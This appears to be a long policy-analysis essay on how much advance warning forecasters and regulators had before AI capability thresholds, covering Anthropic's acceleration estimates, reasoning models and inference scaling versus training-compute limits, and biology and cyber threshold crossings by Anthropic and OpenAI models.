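When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it tested whether AI progress had accelerated. It used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are therefore not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anthropic plotted its best models' scores against time, fitted one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of two would mean that progress was twice as fast after the breakpoint.

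The answer depended on where Anthropic placed the break:

| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

The larger ratio is based on only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A two-point error in one score changes the slope over that period by about 12 points a year, which is most of the original slope. The smaller ratio covers more time and is more believable, but it is just under two.

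Besides using the ratio, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify. It concluded that these advances came from human research without significant help from AI, so the condition about automation was not met. It could not publish the details because they would have helped competitors. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the model the next day to distinguish the company's index more clearly from the public leaderboard.

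In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company estimated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because researchers still need computing power to test ideas, and that a doubling would take about ten times as much uplift. Ryan Greenblatt instead estimated that a genuine fourfold speed-up of staff would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, his figures imply that it doubles when staff are about 5.6 times as productive, while Anthropic's imply about 40 times. A tripwire based on productivity could therefore be set at very different levels depending on which conversion is right.

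Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that the figure of 40 may be meaningful only within this particular survey, which mostly captured impressions. It describes the evidence on how much Mythos speeds up research as extremely limited, and urges Anthropic to publish its modelling or let outsiders review it.

Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored about one point above it, which was within the margin of error. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of schedule and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead. Opus 4.7's score made Mythos Preview's jump look more like an exception, but it was weak evidence against a faster trend. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it was not included in the calculation, and Mythos Preview had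 no time in those nine days to help build a successor.

A single jump and the start of a steeper trend can look identical until several more models arrive. Even a real doubling in the rate of progress would take time to detect. If the index normally rises 14 points a year and that rate doubled, researchers would make six months' usual progress in three months, but the best model would then be only 3.5 points above the old trend line. That is about as far as the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's public score extends on either side.

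### A threshold met by expectation

Later evidence suggested acceleration, but much of it was private. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and that the pace didn't otherwise change. Including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, so an outsider extending the public trend would have missed part of the warning.

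In August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two, although SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

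The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's later estimate of roughly a twofold acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. A company that waited for a ratio clearly above two might wait through several more models.

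On 10 November 2026, in a document for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the disclosure covers the direction of the company's research.

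In the same series of filings, Anthropic had warned in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. Benchmark scores show the results of completed research, so a policy triggered by them will always be somewhat late. Letting an expectation trigger the threshold is a good way to recover some of the lost time.

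The warning is less credible, though, because the officials who have to decide whether to believe it can see its conclusion but little of the reasoning. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing. The filing does not identify the models or give the size or timing of the acceleration the company expects.

It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. Version 3.4 requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed this threshold. Anthropic has said that the company met the threshold, but not that any existing model did, and it is still evaluating the implications. Its plans for this stage include keeping comprehensive logs of critical AI development, searching them for security threats from people or AI systems, and running ambitious security research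 projects.

Some of that preparation began long before the trigger. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026, five weeks before the company disclosed that it had met the threshold. If the same work had begun on the day of that disclosure and taken as long, it would have finished in late June 2027. The dated goal gave the company usable warning without anyone having to know when the threshold would be met.

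### What the laws ask for

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a forecast. A company that signs it must define tiers of systemic risk and describe the protections each would need. It must also estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

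The Code also requires companies to set points during a model's life at which they will run lighter tests. These points can depend on time, training compute, inference compute, the stage of development, or what users and the model can do. For its most capable models, a company must generally update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. At the post-2023 rate, time horizons would grow 2.6-fold in six months.

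California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. The legislature chose which catastrophic dangers the law covers, including expert-level help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control. Large developers set their own capability thresholds and must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess them. They must review the framework at least once a year, and at the same rate, time horizons would grow about sevenfold in that time.

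The law requires more frequent reporting on risks from models used inside a company. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. Given the experience with Anthropic's internal models, these summaries may be the law's most useful source of early warning. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

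New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow California's approach closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Quick reporting can help officials limit the damage and warn others, but it starts only after something has gone wrong.

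Neither state requires a developer to estimate when its models will reach the next threshold. The EU's clause does, but it does not require an estimate of how long the protections for that threshold will take to build. If a company expected to reach the threshold in 12 months but needed 18 to prepare, its regulator would know the expected date but not that the company was already six months behind.

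## Reasoning models as a test of both kinds of forecast

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Researchers had been describing the idea behind them for years, and by then enough benchmark results existed to extend a trend. This makes it possible to compare technique foresight and trend extrapolation on the same event.

OpenAI's announcement included a chart of o1's scores on a difficult mathematics test. The scores rose as the company put more computing power into reinforcement learning and as the model used more on each question. Until then, developers had improved language models mostly by making training runs bigger.

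### Early signs, from Go to word problems

Extra computation during play had long made game programs stronger. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, combined a neural network that suggests promising moves with a search through the possible replies. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) reports that its Elo rating was 3,055 without the search, about the level of a strong professional, and 5,185 with it. Elo predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings, and a gap this large means the version with search should lose only about one game in 200,000 to the version without.

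In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far compute used during play could replace compute used in training. He trained about 200 programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and then varied how much they searched before each move. A program with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much compute on each move. This surprised Jones, who had expected compute to help much more during play than in training. He later reasoned that a search has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare the program for every position.

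In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues reported a related effect in language models in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. When they gave Google's PaLM model eight examples of problems worked out step by step, it set a record on a benchmark of mathematical word problems without further training. The effect appeared only in sufficiently large models.

In February 2023, Noam Brown observed in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that researchers were scaling up training while the computing power used for each answer stayed fixed. Brown had built the first program to beat top human players at no-limit Texas hold 'em poker, and he later helped to build o1. He thought a truly general way to use more computing power per answer would bring "huge, huge gains". But the methods that worked in poker and Go were specific to those games, and he called finding a general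 one a big open question.

### The trade-off that nobody could measure

In mid-2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to reduce one kind of compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates, which the table converts from orders of magnitude into factors.

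| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Searching through possible moves | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Removing parts of the model that matter little | About 10-fold | About 10-fold |
| Making many attempts, when answers are cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Making many attempts, when answers are expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
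| Chain of thought | No estimate | No estimate |

The last row is the technique that became the basis of reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson could not estimate its effect because models at the time either wrote out their reasoning or didn't, so they could not vary the amount. Reinforcement learning later made longer reasoning worthwhile, which let researchers vary it.

Their rule of thumb was about right even for the row they left blank. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that on certain science and mathematics benchmarks, an ordinary model would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale.

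Villalobos and Atkinson also expected the public to get versions of models that were cheap to run, while companies could run much stronger versions on a small scale, for themselves or a few customers. For some tasks, they thought, the extra inference could improve performance as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They urged policymakers to allow for this when designing policies to control dangerous capabilities. They were only partly right about access. OpenAI soon sold reasoning models to the public, but it charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

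They did not expect many economically important tasks to have answers that are easy to check, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

### How much notice the precedents gave

| Precedent | Notice before o1 | What a planner could learn | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | About 7 years | Thinking during play can add enormous strength | A method that works outside games |
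| Jones, April 2021 | 41 months | Play-time compute can replace training compute at a steady rate | Evidence from anything but Hex |
| Wei and colleagues, January 2022 | 32 months | Written reasoning helps large language models | A way to make much longer reasoning pay off |
| Brown, February 2023 | 19 months | A general method would bring very large gains | The method |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, mid-2023 | About 14 months | Limits on training compute could miss strong systems | An estimate for chain of thought |

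The notice got shorter as the forecasts became more useful to policymakers. The first four precedents came at least 18 months before o1, early enough to build a safeguard that takes 18 months. If officials needed another five months to decide, only the first three came early enough. But it is hard to imagine a legislature acting on results from Go, Hex and school mathematics. The first precedent with an explicit consequence for regulation came only about 14 months before o1.

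None of the five precedents included a date or a level of model capability that someone could have watched for. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario did include a date, but it put the technique's success up to a year too late. According to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with Brown after o1 came out, reasoning models could only have worked after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Wei and colleagues had found that model size mattered, but they could not have known how strong a model this later method would need. A planner who knew this in 2022 could have started preparing when a GPT-4-level model arrived, 18 months before o1.

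This list looks more impressive in hindsight than it would have in 2023, because nothing in Villalobos and Atkinson's table indicated that its last row would matter most.

### A break in the trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether progress sped up, using four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools.

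Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score (or its logarithm, for time horizons) and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | The data decide whether and when the pace changed |
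| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | An acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early observations, measured how far the curve's predictions were from the later ones, then added the next observation and repeated. The main measure was the average error up to six months ahead, a period the researchers had chosen beforehand. They also checked predictions for the next observation alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months ahead. They prepared the data in four ways, partly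 so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress, and the main conclusions held each time.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. The reasoning split gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. But several of the accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so the study could not settle how fast progress would be from then on. This matters for planning because the curves are fairly similar for past progress, but their forecasts differ enormously.

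The WeirdML data showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on the benchmark's restricted setting, so models may have gained less on it. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which may have been too short a period to reveal a change in trend.

Epoch AI warns against reading the result too broadly. The three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and companies had deliberately sought improvement. The measures are also not independent, since the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks. Like other gains that depend on quick checking, these are a stronger warning about hacking than about laboratory biology.

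The cause is also uncertain. In the same few months, developers used more inference compute, did more reinforcement learning and began training models to write out their reasoning, and the study cannot separate the effects of these changes. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which looked for a single change of pace, estimated that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1, but that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October.

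### Extending the trend from June 2024

Epoch AI later repeated the ECI analysis with data up to September 2026. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, compared with 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. A forecaster who extended the old trend just before the break could have predicted less than half the growth that followed.

On 20 June 2024 the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 points. A year later, it was OpenAI's o3-pro, at 147.5. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted from three estimates of the earlier pace.

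| Assumed pace | Where the estimate comes from | Forecast for June 2025 | Shortfall | Forecast date for 147.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points a year | A line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 132.3 | 15.2 points | Early 2032 |
| 6 points a year | Non-reasoning models up to February 2025 | 136 | 11.5 points | May 2027 |
| 8 points a year | Epoch AI's earlier analysis, with data from December 2021 | 138 | 9.5 points | August 2026 |

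The exercise is hypothetical, because Epoch AI launched the index later and has since re-estimated the scores. The middle row also gives the forecaster an advantage, because its slope is estimated partly from models that did not yet exist in June 2024. Even so, the forecast is too low by almost two years of progress at the old pace. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, an 11.5-point error means underestimating the length of tasks models can do by a factor of about five.

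Suppose an agency wanted an 18-month safeguard ready when models reached 147.5 points. Assuming progress of 6 points a year, it would have planned to start work in November 2025, five months after o3-pro reached that level. Assuming 8 points a year, it would have started in February 2025 and finished 14 months late.

The jump accounts for less than half of the error. When the first reasoning models came out, Epoch AI's line for them was about 4.7 points above its line for other models. By June 2025, nine months later, the gap was 10.7 points, if the older line is extended that far. The other 6 points came from the steeper slope of the reasoning-model line, so a forecaster who saw the jump on the first day and added it to the old trend would still have missed them.

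The break would also have been hard to recognise from the scores alone. In September 2024, o1-mini scored about 4 points above the old trend, still inside the 90% range for the next record-setting model. The full version of o1, released on 17 December, scored 142.7, above the top of the range, which was then about 139. Someone watching only the scores would therefore not have had clear evidence of a break until three months after the first reasoning models arrived. Even this is optimistic, because Epoch AI calculated the range with data from after the break.

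Someone who understood the technique could have started a new trend line as soon as o1-mini appeared, but this would not have helped immediately. A line through o1-mini and o1 rises by about 23 points a year, which gives a forecast of 154 for June 2025, nearly 7 points too high. The forecaster would have known why the old trend had stopped working but would have needed several more models to measure the new one.

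### Limits on training compute

The people building the models, including Brown, were the first to use the foresight, while lawmakers continued to write rules based on training compute. A few months after Villalobos and Atkinson's study, a US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, enacted a year after o1, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and a developer's revenue to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements. The US has since rescinded its order, but the other two laws remain.

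Ord worked out how a model could escape such a rule in an essay of February 2025, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His rule of thumb gives each order of magnitude of inference compute 0.7 times the value of an order of magnitude of training compute:

effective orders of magnitude = training orders + 0.7 × extra inference orders

If a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's limit, is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model could then perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27 operations, which is above both limits. OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times as much computing power on one benchmark as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord warned that this "threatens to break" the whole approach, though he noted that many methods stop improving long before they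 use that much computing power.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea during a fellowship at MIRI, a research organisation that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. (His analysis does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.) He compared models that reached 70% on a benchmark of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed about 111,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 14, or less than 1.2 orders. That is close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex, and it makes inference a slightly better substitute for training than Ruiloba Portilla concluded.

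He and Ord therefore roughly agree on the rate of exchange but differ on how far it extends. In the public test results that Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores flattened as models used more tokens, in every half-year he examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher for any given number of tokens. If that pattern holds, using more tokens cannot make a 10^24 model perform like a 10^27 one, and a limit on training compute still restricts what people can achieve.

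This is reassuring for ordinary use, but Ruiloba Portilla did not study what may be the most dangerous case, in which a model makes many attempts and a program picks out the successful ones. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that this could replace up to 1,000 times the training compute when answers are easy to check. A factor of 1,000 would cover the gap between 10^24 and 10^27, although it would take a million times the inference compute. Few users could afford that for every question, but an attacker might need only one answer. The number of tokens that models can use productively has also generally grown, so today's plateau may not last.

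### Why the limits were still useful

By October 2025 Ord had softened his conclusion. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he wrote that the new technique complicates limits on training compute but does not necessarily mean regulators should abandon them. Models with the most training compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the limit. Epoch AI also considers training compute a useful proxy for capability, but notes that regulators must either raise a fixed limit over time or deal with a growing number of models above it.

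That defence is persuasive for a policy meant to identify the leading developers and require them to test their models, but less so for one meant to prevent access to a particular dangerous ability. A smaller model can become dangerous while larger ones remain more capable.

Ord cites an estimate that the compute used to train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If reasoning improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, a developer can reach a given ability about 17 months before a regulator relying on training compute would expect it. That is almost as long as it takes to build an 18-month safeguard.

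A regulator could compensate by setting the limit ten times lower, but would then have to oversee many more models. Ord suggests using the lower limit only for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference compute. This rule would be harder to apply, because officials would have to judge how a model was trained as well as how much computing power went into it.

The EU has more room to adapt. Its Code of Practice requires developers to take inference compute into account, and its AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training compute falls below the threshold. Ord says California's SB 53 would not let regulators make a similar switch to capability-based thresholds. Lawmakers can adopt a second trigger like the AI Office's designation power without knowing when a new technique will arrive.

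### Training on the results of longer thinking

Ord described another technique that again has a precedent but no date. AlphaGo Zero used search in training as well as in play. The program played 25,000 games against itself using search, and its developers then trained the network to choose the same moves without searching. They repeated the process, with each improved network making the next round of search stronger. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

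A company could try the same with a language model by letting it think for a long time, training a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeating the process with the new model. If this worked well, each round might take much less time than a major new training run. Ord cautioned in October 2025 that the improvement might soon level off or be confined to subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that nobody had yet seen a company make the full process work on language models.

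By August 2026 Ruiloba Portilla found the conditions for it in place, though public data could not show whether companies were doing it. The cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance had been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, so generating long chains of reasoning as training material had become far cheaper. The estimate is uncertain, and a weighted average that excludes one extreme case gives 27.

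Limits on training compute would deal with this technique differently. The compute used to generate the training material counts towards the total, so a model could easily exceed the EU's limit. But Ord points out that the EU's oversight begins only when a company puts the model on the European market, so a company could run many rounds of the technique internally before any regulator examined the result. He recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future. Regulators could use those disclosures to check whether the technique was working, and forecasters could use them to start a new trend line before the first public release.

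## What warning came before the biology and cyber thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against misuse of its models for weapons, and OpenAI followed in July. In 2026 OpenAI twice raised its rating of its models' hacking ability. Both companies published enough at the time for outsiders to date most of the warnings, but not to tell when staff first suspected that a model was getting close to a threshold.

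### Biology in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 February 2025 and judged that it did not need the company's stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but said there was a real possibility that models in the near future would. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company then began putting the safeguards in place without waiting for a model that needed them. According to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), it announced them with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. That was 87 days after it released Sonnet 3.7.

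Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 required the safeguards when it switched them on, and it kept open the option of removing them. The 12 weeks are therefore the time between a public hint and a precaution. The time between the hint and the dangerous ability itself can't be measured, because Anthropic acted before it knew whether Opus 4 had that ability.

Twelve weeks would have been very little time to build these safeguards from nothing. ASL-3 included more than 100 security controls, along with programs that check requests and answers in real time to block a narrow range of weapons-related content. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives staff a chance to notice. Anthropic described this control as preliminary in May and expected to tighten the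 limits over time, so at least one safeguard was unfinished when it took effect.

OpenAI gave more explicit notice. On 18 June, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create biological or chemical threats. Axios reported the warning the same day in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The first model OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July, 29 days after the notice. As with Opus 4, this was a precaution, and the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

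OpenAI itself had more than four weeks of warning because it ran biology tests while training its models, which gave it early and regular readings. It had also put initial versions of the safeguards on o3, a model it rated below High, and used that experience to fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious activity. OpenAI was still investing in research that would produce evidence more slowly, including laboratory trials with novices, and it conceded that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about weapon-making.

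Governments and laboratories had much less information. The AI Digest's forecasters had thought a High rating in 2025 unlikely. In its June notice, OpenAI gave no date and named no model. It called for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA and better early detection of new pathogens, and announced a July summit on biological defence. Those are the right measures, but no country could have set them up in four weeks. If a government had started work on the day of the notice on a safeguard that takes 18 months to set up, it would finish on 18 December 2026, 17 months after ChatGPT agent came out.

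Anthropic gave a comparable warning about the next biology threshold almost six months ago. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The remark about Sonnet 3.7 came only 12 weeks before Anthropic acted on it, so biosecurity agencies have good reason to start work now instead of waiting for a confirmed crossing.

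### A cyber trend that kept getting steeper

In cybersecurity, officials also had a series of measurements they could extrapolate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software. It gives models self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

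AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

Over an 18-month planning period, the horizon would grow about 4.8-fold at the November rate and about 14-fold at the revised February rate. The February figure was an internal estimate, and the post that explains it already covers Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Officials who worked with AISI could therefore have known about the faster pace before the post's readers did.

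Extending either trend would have predicted an eight-hour horizon much too late. Eight hours is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or about 4.9 doublings. Counting from that model's release, those doublings would take until around the start of 2029 at the November rate and around the end of August 2027 at the February rate. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's exercises of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison is rough, because six exercises cannot establish an 80% horizon and a stronger starting model would make both dates earlier. But hacking ability had already exceeded expectations once, on Cybench in 2025.

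One limit on how much warning AISI's test can give is that a model may use only 2.5 million tokens on each exercise. AISI keeps this cap so that it can compare models from different years, and because without it the best models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The cap makes models look weaker than they are. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulations and thinks models would do even better with more. Recent models gain the most from a bigger allowance, so the capped results probably understate both what a well-funded attacker could do now and how fast that is growing.

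The other limit is the shortage of long exercises. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time even with the cap, and the sixth every time once testers lifted it. With so few failures, AISI cannot tell where the models' reliability would start to drop. METR's suite ran out of hard tasks in the same months, so both main series stopped giving useful measurements of the most capable models just as the pace seemed to be changing.

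The trend up to February was fairly robust. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's results for software over the same period imply 4.2 months. Both series had been steady, but their agreement gave no warning of the jump that followed.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over in a long series of steps. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. That version also completed a harder range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI would have missed this gain if it tested only when a model with a new name was released. A reassuring result may therefore apply only to the version tested.

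AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model, not a prediction, and says the evidence does not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold" or how well models would do against real, defended systems. The ranges it was using then had no active defenders. As with METR's series, a planner would have had to work out by other means what level was dangerous.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

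On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. They used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company restricted access on its own judgement.

Analysts took another two months to work out how surprising the model was. *How good is Mythos?*, written about four weeks after the announcement, pooled the public results and found that the model was roughly on schedule. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index using a modified version of the ECI's method. It found that the model was much further ahead of the trend since early 2025.

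| | *How good is Mythos?* (May) | Epoch AI (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, months ahead of the cyber trend | 0.75 (90th percentile: 2.6) | 7 (90% interval: 3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5, months ahead of the cyber trend | 1.36 (90th percentile: 4.8) | 3 (90% interval: 1 to 5) |
| Main evidence | AISI's early tests, a Microsoft benchmark and CyberGym | The same sources, plus newer and harder benchmarks |

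The estimates for GPT-5.5 are compatible, but those for Mythos Preview don't overlap. Much of the difference probably comes from the version tested. Epoch explains that some evaluators had an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing participants received a much stronger one. The May analysis uses results AISI obtained before it tested the stronger version, and Epoch attributes Microsoft's result to the early version too.

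The two analyses also disagree about CyberGym. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted, and the May analysis treats this as its best evidence against a large jump. Epoch suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated because of faults in how it was built. If so, no model could have shown a large lead on it. Epoch's estimate better describes the model that Anthropic distributed, but it is still very uncertain, with an interval of 3 to 13 months.

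When a model arrives ahead of the trend, planners lose preparation time. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to prepare, and an agency had scheduled it for when the trend would reach Mythos Preview's level. The safeguard would have been seven months late, or three to 13 months late across Epoch's interval. The agency also couldn't have read Epoch's estimate until 65 days after the announcement. A month before the estimate came out, a careful analysis of public data would have led the agency to conclude that nothing unusual had happened.

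*How good is Mythos?* raises a fair objection to all such comparisons. It dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, which makes Mythos Preview look further ahead. Which date matters depends on the danger. A model can be stolen as soon as it exists, but the danger from ordinary criminals begins only when they can use its abilities, and by June they still could not use Mythos Preview's cyber ability. The public version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5, passes requests about cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 was on general sale and cost four to five times less per token than Mythos Preview, so an attacker with a fixed budget may have found it more useful.

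Epoch's seven-month figure applies mainly to turning known flaws into working attacks. It is much less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a leap at finding flaws. Records from 21 notable organisations show 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and a sharp rise in spending would uncover more flaws even if the model were no better. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

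Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. If so, an important part of the danger arrived some time before April, and many people noticed only when a company paid to use that ability on a large scale.

### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI first released a model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The next level is Critical, at which a model can attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore knew for about six months that Critical was next, but the final part of the warning took only days.

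OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in Astra, a model still in development. The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. (OpenAI later gave 7 August as the date of this finding.) The main dates, from OpenAI's own posts, are:

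| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity |
| Early August | Tested Astra for a few days |
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability |
| 7 August | Published a notice and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run |
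| 28 August | Restarted a large run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |

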